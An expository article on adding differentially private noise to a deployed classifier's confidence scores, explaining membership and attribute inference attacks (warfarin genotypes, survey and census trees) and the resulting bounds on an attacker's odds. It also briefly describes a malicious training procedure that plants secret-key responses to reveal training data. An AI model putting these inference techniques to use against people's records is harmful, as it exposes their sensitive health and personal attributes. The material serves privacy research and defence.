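# Adding noise to a deployed model's confidence scores to limit attribute inference

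## Confidence scores, the people behind them, and differential privacy

A machine-learning model's answers can reveal facts about the people whose records were used to train it, even when nobody outside the organisation that runs it sees the records or the model. Many organisations keep their models on their own servers and let customers or partners send in a case and get back a prediction, usually with a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the prediction is correct. The score depends very slightly on every record in the training data, and somebody who already knows a good deal about a person can sometimes use that dependence to guess a fact they lack, such as a diagnosis or a past treatment. Researchers call this attribute inference. One defence is to add random noise to each score before it leaves the server, in an amount set by differential privacy, a mathematical definition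 of privacy that dates from 2006.

### What a deployed model returns

For each case, a classifier computes one number per possible answer, and the numbers add up to 1. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) call this list a prediction vector and its entries confidence values. When there are only two possible answers, one number determines the other. If one of those answers is unwelcome, such as a patient returning to hospital or a borrower defaulting, people call its number a risk score. A service can also withhold the numbers and return only the most probable answer, called a hard label.

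Services return confidence scores, even though a hard label would give an attacker less information, because users can do things with a score that they cannot do with a label. A clinic that can make fifty follow-up calls a week can phone the fifty patients with the highest scores. A bank that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan should refuse credit when the risk of default exceeds 10%, and a bank with other costs will set a different threshold. A doctor can combine the score with new evidence. A relapse risk of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7, and a test result four times as common among patients who go on to relapse as among those who do not raises the odds to 12 to 7, or a risk of 0.63, provided the test adds information the model did not already have. Large errors in the score harm all three uses, so adding noise can make the scores less useful.

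The leak arises because training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average error over the training records. Each record contributes one term to that average, so the trained model fits those records slightly better than it would have without them, and its scores on them tend to be slightly too confident in the recorded answer. This effect is tiny in a small model trained on plenty of data, but in a large model trained on too little data it is called overfitting, and it can be big enough to detect from the model's outputs.

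Shokri and colleagues measured how much confidence scores can leak. They used Google's and Amazon's commercial services, in default settings, to build classifiers from 10,000 retail-transaction records, then tried to tell from the returned scores alone whether a given record had been in the training data. Guessing would be right half the time. Their median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, and it exceeded 70% on a set of Texas hospital discharges. This attack is called membership inference, and it is closely related to attribute inference. Dwork and Feldman point out in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) that an attacker can use the same test to infer a missing value in a partial record. Shokri and colleagues' results show that scores can leak, but they are weak evidence of how much a small, well-regularised model leaks, because the models they tested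 overfitted.

### Three groups of people

Much confusion about privacy in machine learning comes from running together people who stand in quite different relations to the model.

Training people are those whose records the organisation used to build the model. Queried people are those whose details somebody sends to the finished model to get a score. Bystanders are in neither group, but they resemble the people in the training data closely enough that what the model learned applies to them too. One person can belong to two groups, as when a patient whose record helped train the clinic's model returns a year later for a score.

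A confidence score is meant to give information about the person queried. If the model returns 0.31 for a patient, anybody who sees the score learns something about that patient, and no privacy technique can prevent this while leaving the service useful. Shokri and colleagues make this point using the Dalenius desideratum, an old ideal from official statistics. Applied to models, it requires that a model reveal nothing about its input that was not known beforehand, which no useful model can achieve.

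General facts can expose people whose data was never used. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard example. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a certain man smokes raises his premiums. The study has affected him, perhaps harmed him, but it would have done so whether or not he took part, so Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak of his data. A model that has learned a strong link between visible traits and a hidden condition exposes everyone with those traits in the same way, including people who were not in its training data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) states that differential privacy gives no bound on inferences from statistics about the training distribution.

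A differential privacy guarantee for training data covers the people whose records are in it, but it limits only the extra exposure that comes from including those records. The model's general findings can still be used to infer things about them, as they can about anyone else.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, and no single output has it or lacks it. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's record; the literature calls them neighbours. Run the procedure on each. If every possible output is about as likely with $D$ as with $D'$, then somebody who looks at the output has little to go on in deciding which dataset produced it. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

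$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

In the definition of differential privacy, the probabilities come only from the noise in the procedure. The datasets are fixed, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

Epsilon bounds the ratio between the two probabilities. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one dataset can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely as the other does. The factor is 1.65 at 0.5, 2.72 at 1, and about 22,000 at 10, which is hardly a guarantee. Dwork and Roth's opening example, a coin-flipping method from survey research, illustrates the scale. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes/no question flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully; on heads they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Respondents whose true answer is yes say "yes" with probability 3/4, and those whose true answer is no say it with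 probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the survey has $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. A "yes" is evidence that the true answer is yes, but any respondent can plausibly attribute it to the coin.

Delta is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, and it has to be much smaller than one over the number of people. A procedure that picks one of 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole file satisfies the inequality with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/10{,}000$, though it is clearly not private. Values of $10^{-5}$ or below are usual for data of this size.

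Authors define neighbouring datasets differently. Dwork and Roth let $D'$ be $D$ with one record added or removed, which suits a person deciding whether to take part in a study. The other convention replaces one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a replacement guarantee is typically twice as strong at the same epsilon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025).

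The difference between the add-or-remove and replacement conventions matters for attribute inference. The attacker often assumes that the person's record is in the data and wants to learn one value inside it, so the two datasets they are trying to tell apart differ by a replacement. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and Jälkö (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, built attacks to measure leakage in this setting. The results were inconsistent with the guarantees reported under the add-or-remove convention but stayed within the replacement ones. Quoting an add-or-remove epsilon as protection for an attribute therefore overstates the protection, and the right neighbours for this problem are datasets of equal size that differ in one person's record.

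### Noise on a simple average

Suppose a clinic publishes the exact share of its 10,000 patients who have diabetes. The count is 1,200, so the share is 0.12. An outsider knows the status of 9,999 of the patients, 1,199 of whom have the disease. The outsider can multiply 0.12 by 10,000 to get 1,200 and conclude that the last patient has diabetes, so averaging over thousands of people did not protect that patient's privacy.

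The remedy starts from the sensitivity of the published quantity, the most that replacing one person's record can change it. For a function $f$ that returns a single number,

$$\Delta=\max_{D,D'}|f(D)-f(D')| ,$$

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbours. One patient can move this average by at most $1/10{,}000=0.0001$. The Laplace mechanism adds to the true answer a random number $Z$ whose probability density is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$, a sharp peak at zero with tails falling off evenly on both sides, and it sets the scale to $b=\Delta/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the scale is 0.0002. Laplace noise stays within about three times its scale 95% of the time, so the published figure will usually lie between 0.1194 and 0.1206. Nobody planning diabetes care will notice.

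The outsider will. They now have to decide between a true share of 0.1200 and one of 0.1199 on the evidence of a noisy number $z$. The two densities at $z$ differ by the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|z-0.1199|-|z-0.1200|}{0.0002}\right)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.0002}\right)=e^{0.5}\approx 1.65 ,$$

because the distances from $z$ to two points can never differ by more than the gap between the points. The same argument works for any function and any sensitivity, and it is the whole proof that the Laplace mechanism is $(\varepsilon,0)$-differentially private. The proof assumes perfect real-number arithmetic, though. Dwork and Roth warn that careless floating-point code can produce outputs that are possible under one dataset and impossible under its neighbour, which destroys the guarantee.

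The noise depends only on the sensitivity and epsilon. A clinic with 100 patients and the same 12% share would have a sensitivity of 0.01 and a noise scale of 0.02, so its published figure could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

The Gaussian mechanism uses bell-curve noise instead. Far out in its tails the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit, so for any finite epsilon it needs a positive delta. The textbook formula for its standard deviation is $\sigma=\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, which Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show to be wasteful for small epsilon and impossible to extend to large values; its proof covers only epsilon below 1. They derive the exact condition. With $r=\Delta/\sigma$, the sensitivity measured in standard deviations of the noise, the guarantee holds if and only if

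$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)\;\le\;\delta+e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A computer solves this for $\sigma$ in an instant. For the clinic's average at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of 0.00097 and the exact condition about 0.00070. Laplace noise at the same epsilon has a standard deviation of only 0.00028, so for a single number released once it is the better choice here. Gaussian noise comes into its own with long lists of numbers, because its sensitivity is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, whereas Laplace noise needs the sum of the changes in every entry. If one person can shift each of 100 entries by 0.01, the length is 0.1 and the sum is 1. It also tends to do better when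 the same data must support many releases.

If a computation uses a differentially private output and does not go back to the data, its result is also differentially private, with the same epsilon and delta. This property is called post-processing. It holds because any event about the processed result is also an event about the original output, which the inequality already covers. The clinic can therefore round its noisy average, clip it to lie between 0 and 1, or turn a noisy risk score into a hard label without weakening the guarantee. An attacker's analysis of the output, however clever, cannot weaken it either. Choosing the cut-off for the hard label by looking at the training records again would be a new use of the data, which post-processing does not cover.

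### Noise in the model or noise in the answers

Private training puts the randomness into the model. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out two ways to do this for models like logistic regression. One adds noise to the finished parameters, and the other adds a random term to the training objective before minimising it. The usual method for neural networks limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step. In each case the parameters are differentially private, and because post-processing preserves differential privacy, so is every score the clinic computes from them. The clinic could answer a million queries, or publish the model, with no further loss of privacy. However, the noise has to protect against an attacker who has the parameters. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private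 Autoregressive Generation*, object that a service which exposes only outputs is then adding noise to protect against an attacker it does not face.

Adding noise to a deployed model's confidence scores is a form of private prediction, which leaves the model unchanged and randomises its answers. Dwork and Feldman, who defined the setting, had in mind services such as credit bureaus and medical diagnosis, where users need predictions but not the model itself. Their definition applies the differential privacy inequality to the entire exchange of queries and answers, and lets the attacker choose each query after seeing earlier replies. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) explain in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that the approach is appealing because an answer contains far fewer numbers than a model and changes far less when the training data change slightly. An image classifier with millions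 of parameters may return only 1,000 scores. However, each answer uses up part of a finite privacy allowance, so the service can answer only a limited number of queries. In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) found that private training gave better accuracy than private prediction for the same privacy in many realistic settings, and Zhu and colleagues concede that private prediction has seen limited adoption.

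### The clinic's model

A small model makes the trade-offs concrete. A clinic has records of 10,000 patients and wants to predict which of them will be back in hospital within a year. Each patient $i$ is a list of numbers $x_i$ (age, blood pressure, past diagnoses and so on) together with an outcome $y_i$, which is $+1$ for patients who returned and $-1$ for the rest. The clinic divides every list by a constant chosen in advance and shortens any that are still too long, so that no $x_i$ has Euclidean length above 1. It then fits a binary logistic regression by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

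$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\theta^{\top}x_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,\qquad n=10{,}000,\quad \lambda=0.01 .$$

The last term is the regulariser, which penalises large parameters. For a new case $x$ the service returns the risk score $1/(1+e^{-\theta^{\top}x})$.

Because the inputs have length at most 1, the gradient of a single patient's term in the sum also has length at most 1, whatever the patient's record contains. The regulariser limits how far a gradient of that size can move the parameters. By a bound in *Accuracy First* (2017), replacing one patient moves $\theta$ by at most $2/(n\lambda)=0.02$. With $\lambda=0$ there would be no such limit. Setting $\lambda=0.01$ is still mild, because it caps the length of $\theta$ at about 11.8, which allows a risk score as high as 0.99999.

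The outsider knows one training patient's full record, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient returned to hospital, except for one sensitive yes/no input to the model, such as past treatment for alcohol dependence. The outsider can send cases to the service and read the scores that come back, but never sees $\theta$. Differential privacy also allows for an attacker who has the complete records of the other 9,999 patients as well. For that attacker, only two training sets are possible, identical except for one entry in one record, and each would have produced its own model. Every score comes from one of those two models, and the noise has to make it hard to tell which.

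## How a confidence score is used to infer a hidden attribute

The outsider at the clinic wants one missing entry in one patient's record, the hidden attribute $t$ (past treatment for alcohol dependence, yes or no). The outsider knows the outcome $y$ and the patient's other details $v$, has access to the model, and has some idea of how common each value of $t$ is.

### What counts as success

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define this problem as an experiment. The experimenter trains a model on $n$ records drawn at random from a population, then chooses a target, who is either one of the $n$ people in the training data or someone new from the same population. The attacker gets the target's partial record and access to the model, and succeeds by naming the exact value of the hidden attribute $t$.

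An attacker's raw success rate means little here. If 90% of patients have never had the treatment, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything. The attacker's advantage is the success rate minus a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. Suppose an attacker is right for 70% of people in the training data and 66% of people outside it, while the best possible guesser without the model, who knows the population and the partial record, is right 60% of the time. Measured against the success rate for outsiders, the advantage is 4 points, which is the added exposure from being in the training data. Measured against the guesser without the model, it is 10 points, and 6 of those come from general patterns that the model would expose for anyone.

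Yeom and colleagues compare an attacker's success on people in the training data with their success on outsiders, to isolate the harm that comes from being included. They acknowledge that an attacker can inflate this difference by deliberately answering wrongly whenever the target seems not to be in the training data. They reply that such an attacker has already inferred membership, so some information has leaked. Much of the other work on these attacks uses a cruder baseline, the success rate from always guessing the most common value.

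Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) avoid the choice in *DeSIA*. They attack published counts, such as census tables, rather than models, but someone testing a model could use the same method. Before releasing anything, the defender replaces everybody's sensitive value with a random draw. Nothing else about a person then helps an attacker guess it, so any success above chance must come from the release. The test is less realistic, though, because scrambling the clinic's treatment column would also destroy the link between treatment and returning to hospital, which the model is supposed to learn.

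Membership inference, the attack in Shokri and colleagues' experiments, starts from a complete record, whereas in attribute inference the attacker often assumes the record was in the training data and is missing one of its values.

"Reconstruction" is a looser term. Mao and colleagues use it for rebuilding a whole dataset, which would reveal every attribute at once but rarely succeeds in full. Other researchers use it for producing a likeness of a person. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart took a face-recognition model trained on 40 people, started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen name. Skilled workers shown the best resulting images could pick the right person from a line-up about 95% of the time. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo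 and colleagues (2022) point out that this kind of attack produces a typical member of a class, which need not match any training record. The literature uses "model inversion" for both this attack and attribute inference, which has caused much confusion.

### Genotypes from warfarin doses

Black-box attacks on hidden attributes began with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients to predict the dose from genes, age, height, weight and other details. They then tested whether an attacker could use the model in reverse, inferring a patient's genotype from the patient's actual stable dose and some or all of the non-genetic details.

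The attacker fills in each possible genotype in turn and asks the model what dose it predicts. A genotype gains weight if it is common and if the predicted dose lies close to the real one:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_{t}\;\Pr[t]\cdot\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-f(v,t))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f(v,t)$ is the predicted dose, $y$ the actual dose, and $\sigma$ the model's typical error, which researchers often publish with the model. A patient on an unusually low dose probably carries a variant for which the model predicts low doses. If the attacker is missing other details too, they sum the weights over all the values those details could take.

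For VKORC1, always guessing the most common of the three variants is right 36% of the time, while the attack was right 58% of the time. A regression trained on the same data to predict the genotype was only about 5 points more accurate than the attack, so attacking the dosing model recovered most of what a linear model could extract. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the regression did better.

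An attacker could get most of the 22-point gain on VKORC1 against any warfarin patient whose dose they knew, because the attack was only 3 points more accurate on the training patients than on patients outside the training data. That difference is real, since it persisted over 100 different splits of the data. The 36% baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores everything the attacker knows about the patient.

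### From labels to scores

The 2015 paper extended the method to decision trees, which output a category. A category has no numerical distance from the true outcome, so the attacker replaces the bell curve with a table of how often the model outputs each category for each true outcome, then multiplies by the prior as before. Despite the paper's title, this black-box version doesn't use confidence scores. The white-box version does. In that version, the attacker downloads the tree and reads how many training records went down each branch, the counts from which the tree's confidence scores are calculated.

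Fredrikson and colleagues tested the black-box and white-box attacks on decision trees that users of BigML, a commercial machine-learning service, had published. One tree came from a survey of 553 people about steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. For the 332 who had answered both that question and the one about steak, always guessing "no" was right 82.9% of the time, the black-box attack 85.8% and the white-box attack 86.4%. Both attacks found about 12 of the roughly 57 people who had admitted cheating, with two false positives for the black-box attack and none for the white-box attack. On a second tree, which the researchers tested on 16,127 people, the hidden attribute was whether someone had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Both attacks were less accurate there than always guessing "no". Everyone the white-box attack identified had answered "yes",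 but it found only 0.7% of the people who had.

When the service returns a score, the attacker can use it directly instead of the table. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* gives two forms of this attack. In the plain form, the attacker picks the candidate value for which the model gives the true outcome the highest confidence. In the weighted form, the attacker first multiplies each confidence by $\Pr[t\mid v]$, the probability of the candidate value $t$ given the rest of the record $v$. Earlier attacks used the overall frequency of $t$ instead, and so assumed that a person's attributes are unrelated to one another.

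Mehnaz and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting the plain form to work. The model was trained on the true record, so the true value should tend to produce a correct and more confident answer, while a false value should more often produce a mistake. Their attacker queries the model once per candidate value. If only one value yields the correct answer, the attacker chooses it, and if several do, the one with the highest confidence. If none does, the attacker chooses the value for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer. With only two possible outcomes, as at the clinic, these three rules are together equivalent to the plain form.

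### The clinic's patient

In a hypothetical example, a patient in the training data returned to hospital within the year. The outsider submits the patient's record with past treatment set to "yes" and gets a risk score of 0.30, then with "no" and gets 0.25. Among patients with the same other details, 10% have had the treatment.

Imagine 1,000 such patients, and suppose the scores are accurate. Of the 100 with past treatment, 30 return to hospital. Of the 900 without it, 225 return. The patient in question is one of 255 who returned, and 30 of those had the treatment, so the probability is 11.8%. In odds,

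$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.30}{0.25}\approx 0.133 .$$

If the patient had not returned, the relevant scores would be 0.70 and 0.75, and the probability would fall to 9.4%. Because the patient did return, the two queries raised the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 12%, and the best guess is still "no". "Yes" would become the better guess only if the score under "yes" were more than nine times the score under "no", which would require past treatment to multiply the odds of returning by more than nine.

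An outsider who uses the plain form ignores the 10% and answers "yes", because 0.30 is higher than 0.25. In a logistic regression, the treatment attribute has a single coefficient with the same sign for everybody, so the plain form always answers "yes" for patients who returned and "no" for those who did not, whatever their other attributes. That rule is right for 705 of the 1,000 imagined patients, while always answering "no" is right for 900.

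The same thing seems to have happened in one of Mehnaz and colleagues' main experiments. They attacked a decision tree that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than \$50,000, and tried to infer whether each of the 35,222 people in the training data was married. The baseline accuracy was 52.1%, and by their counts the score-based attack was right 70.3% of the time. But it answered "married" for nearly everyone above \$50,000 and "single" for nearly everyone below. That rule would have been right for 70.1% of the same people without any model. The attack worked equally well on people outside the training data, as one would expect of a rule about income and marriage.

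Such attacks can still do harm. Most people could guess that high earners are more often married, but a model may encode a link that the attacker did not know, such as one between a drug dose and a gene. However, an attack that does better than always guessing the most common value is poor evidence that the model has leaked anybody's record. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* later found that black-box attacks rarely beat guessing without the model.

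The results were different with a small training set. On a tree trained on 331 people from the steak survey, the score-based attack picked the correct age group out of four 47% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. For 75 of those people, exactly one age group made the tree predict their steak preference correctly, and that group was the true one in 72 cases. Mehnaz and colleagues had too few records to test the attack on people outside the training set, but a tree trained on a few hundred people can easily fit individuals.

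### What a score adds to a label

At a cut-off of 0.5, both of the outsider's queries would return the same hard label, "will not return", so the outsider would learn nothing from them. When the two scores differ by about 0.05, labels distinguish the candidate values only for patients whose scores are within 0.05 of the cut-off, whereas scores allow a comparison for every patient.

Scores also expose the model itself. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the score $s$ for an input $x$, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, equal $\theta^{\top}x$, so each exact score gives one linear equation in the parameters $\theta$. An outsider who submits as many linearly independent inputs as there are parameters can solve for $\theta$ and then compute any further score without querying the model.

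Hard labels are no cure, though: a label-only attack by Mehnaz and colleagues did about as well as their score-based one.

### Overfitting and the people in the training data

The gap between people in the training data and everyone else, which was 3 points in the warfarin study, is the part that depends on a person's own record. Yeom and colleagues connect this gap to overfitting, starting with how an attacker infers whether someone was in the training data. Suppose a classifier is right on every training record and on 80% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that a person was in the training data whenever the model is right will identify everyone who was and wrongly flag 80% of those who weren't. The 20-point difference between those rates equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. This attack works even if the model returns only labels, without confidence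 scores.

An attacker can use a membership test to infer a hidden attribute. The attacker completes the partial record with each candidate value, runs the test on each completed record, and picks the most common value among those that pass. Only the true record was in the training data, so only it should pass. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments on the warfarin data, this attack beat the direct one, and both worked better the more the model overfit.

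An attribute attack that does better on people in the training data than on others can also be turned into a membership attack. The attacker hides one attribute of a complete record, runs the attribute attack, and declares the person a member if the result is correct. The membership advantage then equals the attribute advantage. By this measure, attribute inference is at least as hard as membership inference.

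Overfitting alone is not enough for an attribute attack, because the hidden attribute must also affect the model's answer. Yeom and colleagues work out the simplest case, a regression with a hidden attribute that is equally likely to take either of two values. Let $\tau$ be the difference between the two predictions, and let the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on training people and $\sigma_D$ on others. The attacker picks the value whose prediction lies closer to the true outcome. That guess is right with probability $\Phi(\tau/2\sigma_S)$ for a training person and $\Phi(\tau/2\sigma_D)$ for anybody else. With $\sigma_S=1$:

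| Effect of the attribute, $\tau$ | Right about training people | Right about others, slight overfitting ($\sigma_D=1.1$) | Right about others, heavy overfitting ($\sigma_D=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 54% | 52% |
| 2 | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attacker can infer an attribute for everyone if it has an enormous effect on the prediction, and for no one if it has almost no effect. Being in the training data matters most between these extremes, and only when the model overfits. None of the attacks worked on a model of film ratings with 17,769 inputs, perhaps because any single input is likely to matter little. Mehnaz and colleagues likewise doubt that attribute inference is a realistic threat when a dataset has very many attributes.

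A model that does not overfit can still leak information about its training data. Yeom and colleagues altered a training procedure so that the finished model would give prearranged answers to secret queries derived from each training record. Their image classifiers lost between 1.4 and 4.7 points of accuracy, and anyone with the secret keys could identify the training images almost perfectly, even for a model of handwritten digits that barely overfitted. The attack requires a malicious supplier, so it is weak evidence about an honest clinic's model, but it shows that good performance on new data does not prove privacy.

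The clinic's own model overfits very little. Replacing one patient's record moves $\theta$ by at most 0.02. Since no input vector is longer than 1, the log-odds for any case also move by at most 0.02, and the score by at most a quarter of that, 0.005. The 0.05 difference between the "yes" and "no" scores therefore depends little on this patient's record, and the outsider's calculation would work about as well on someone whose record was not in the training data.

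Differential privacy allows for an attacker who has the other 9,999 records, and that attacker can detect even a shift smaller than 0.005. If they also know the training procedure, they can train both candidate models and submit the same case to each. If one returns 0.2500 and the other 0.2507, the exact score from the clinic's server shows which candidate matches the deployed model, however rare the treatment is. The published attacks do not work this way, because hardly any outsider has those records.

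## What differential privacy guarantees about one released score

Suppose the clinic adds enough noise to make each risk score $\varepsilon$-differentially private on its own, where neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. If the outsider submits one case and gets one noisy score back, differential privacy limits how far that score can shift the outsider's estimate of the probability that the patient was treated for alcohol dependence. The limit depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the outsider's earlier estimate.

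### The limit on the attacker's odds

For the attacker who already has the other 9,999 records, the training set is either $D_1$, in which the patient had the treatment, or $D_0$, in which the patient did not. When the noisy service $M$ returns a score $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{yes}\mid s]}{\Pr[\text{no}\mid s]}=\frac{\Pr[\text{yes}]}{\Pr[\text{no}]}\times\frac{\Pr[M(D_1)=s]}{\Pr[M(D_0)=s]} ,$$

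with densities in place of probabilities if the noise is continuous. $D_1$ and $D_0$ are neighbours, so with delta at zero the last ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Swapping the two datasets in the definition shows that it is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$. One answer can therefore multiply or divide the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, though a second answer can do so again. The attacker's computing power and choice of case make no difference to the limit.

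At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor is 2.72. An attacker who thought the treatment 10% likely holds odds of 1 to 9. The score can raise them to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23%. The same calculation for other starting points and other values of epsilon gives these ceilings:

| Probability before the score | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
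|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 23% | 69% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 52% | 62% | 73% | 95% | 99.995% |

At $\varepsilon=10$ the guarantee gives almost no protection. A single score could make an attacker practically certain of something they had thought 10% likely, or raise their belief in something from one in 10,000 to more than 50%.

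Some procedures reach these ceilings. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes one that reports whether a particular person has a cancer record and flips the answer with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the report is wrong 27% of the time, so an attacker who started at 50% can be right 73% of the time by trusting it. Because this procedure reaches the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit, no lower limit can hold in general.

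Epsilon limits what a noisy risk score can reveal about the worst-case patient and question, and a score usually reveals much less. In the earlier example, the two candidate models returned 0.2500 and 0.2507. No patient can change any score by more than 0.005, so Laplace noise of scale 0.005 is enough for $\varepsilon=1$. The densities of the noisy score under the two models then differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.0007/0.005}\approx1.15$, so an attacker's 10% suspicion can rise only to 11.3%.

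A limit on the odds also differs from a limit on correct guesses. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who starts out 10% sure that someone has the attribute can become at most 23% sure, so "no" remains the better guess whatever the score is. The score can change that guess only if $e^{\varepsilon}$ exceeds 9, which requires $\varepsilon$ above about 2.2. But an insurer who sets premiums by probability could use an increase from 10% to 23%.

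### Attackers who know less

An outsider who lacks the other 9,999 records has to average over everything those records might contain. The ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each possible version of them, so the ratio of the averages is also at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, provided the outsider's beliefs about the other patients are the same whether this patient's attribute is "yes" or "no".

This condition can fail. If the attribute is a hereditary disease and the patient's identical twin is also in the training data, changing "yes" to "no" changes two records, and the odds can change by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai et al., 2025) treats independence between records as a basic requirement. The condition also fails when the outsider learns a general pattern from the score that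 applies to the patient, which differential privacy is not designed to prevent.

Kifer and colleagues avoid the condition by instead comparing what an attacker concludes from the real output with what the same attacker would conclude if the organisation had replaced the person's record with a fixed, unrelated one before computing anything. General patterns appear in both outputs, so they do not affect the comparison, and the guarantee needs no assumption about what the attacker knows.

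### Why an add-or-remove guarantee counts double

Many published values of $\varepsilon$ are defined for adding or removing one record. Changing an attribute in a record from "yes" to "no" then counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and each can change an attacker's odds by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, therefore derive a limit of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ on the change in the odds. With an add-or-remove $\varepsilon$ of 1, an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to 45%, or from 50% to 88%.

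The doubling does not apply to some releases. In a noisy count of patients who had the treatment, a "no" record adds nothing, so replacing a "yes" with a "no" changes the count by one, just as removing the "yes" record would. This reasoning does not apply to a risk score, because every record influences the model, whatever it contains.

Pathiraja and Reiter use the formula in reverse to choose $\varepsilon$. An organisation decides the largest factor $B$ by which anyone's odds may grow, then sets $\varepsilon=\tfrac12\ln B$. If the odds may at most double, $\varepsilon$ is 0.35, and if they may grow at most fivefold, it is 0.80. Under a replacement guarantee, the formula becomes $\varepsilon=\ln B$, and the same limits give 0.69 and 1.61.

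In a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a bowel illness, about half of the 1,095 participants were ill. The disease affects about 0.125% of the population, so learning that somebody took part raises the probability that they are ill to about 50%, even before the researchers publish any statistics. Epsilon limits only how much a published statistic can further change that probability.

### When delta is above zero

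With Gaussian noise, a few rare outputs favour one dataset over the other by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the limit on the odds can fail. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, work out how often. An $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee implies that, for any larger $\varepsilon'$, the ratio stays between $e^{-\varepsilon'}$ and $e^{\varepsilon'}$ except with probability at most

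$$\delta'=\frac{\delta\,(1+e^{-\varepsilon'})}{1-e^{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}} .$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the odds stay within a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$ in all but at most 1.8 of every 100,000 releases. When Sørensen and colleagues simulated Gaussian noise, their limits on an attacker's beliefs failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows. Those beliefs were about whether somebody is in the data at all, but they depend on the same ratio.

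### The curve of error rates

A single pair of epsilon and delta is a crude summary of what noise does. A fuller summary starts from a test in which the attacker looks at the output and declares "yes" or "no". The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is how often they declare "yes" when the truth is "no", and the miss rate is how often they declare "no" when the truth is "yes". An attacker can always reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before declaring "yes", but will then miss more often.

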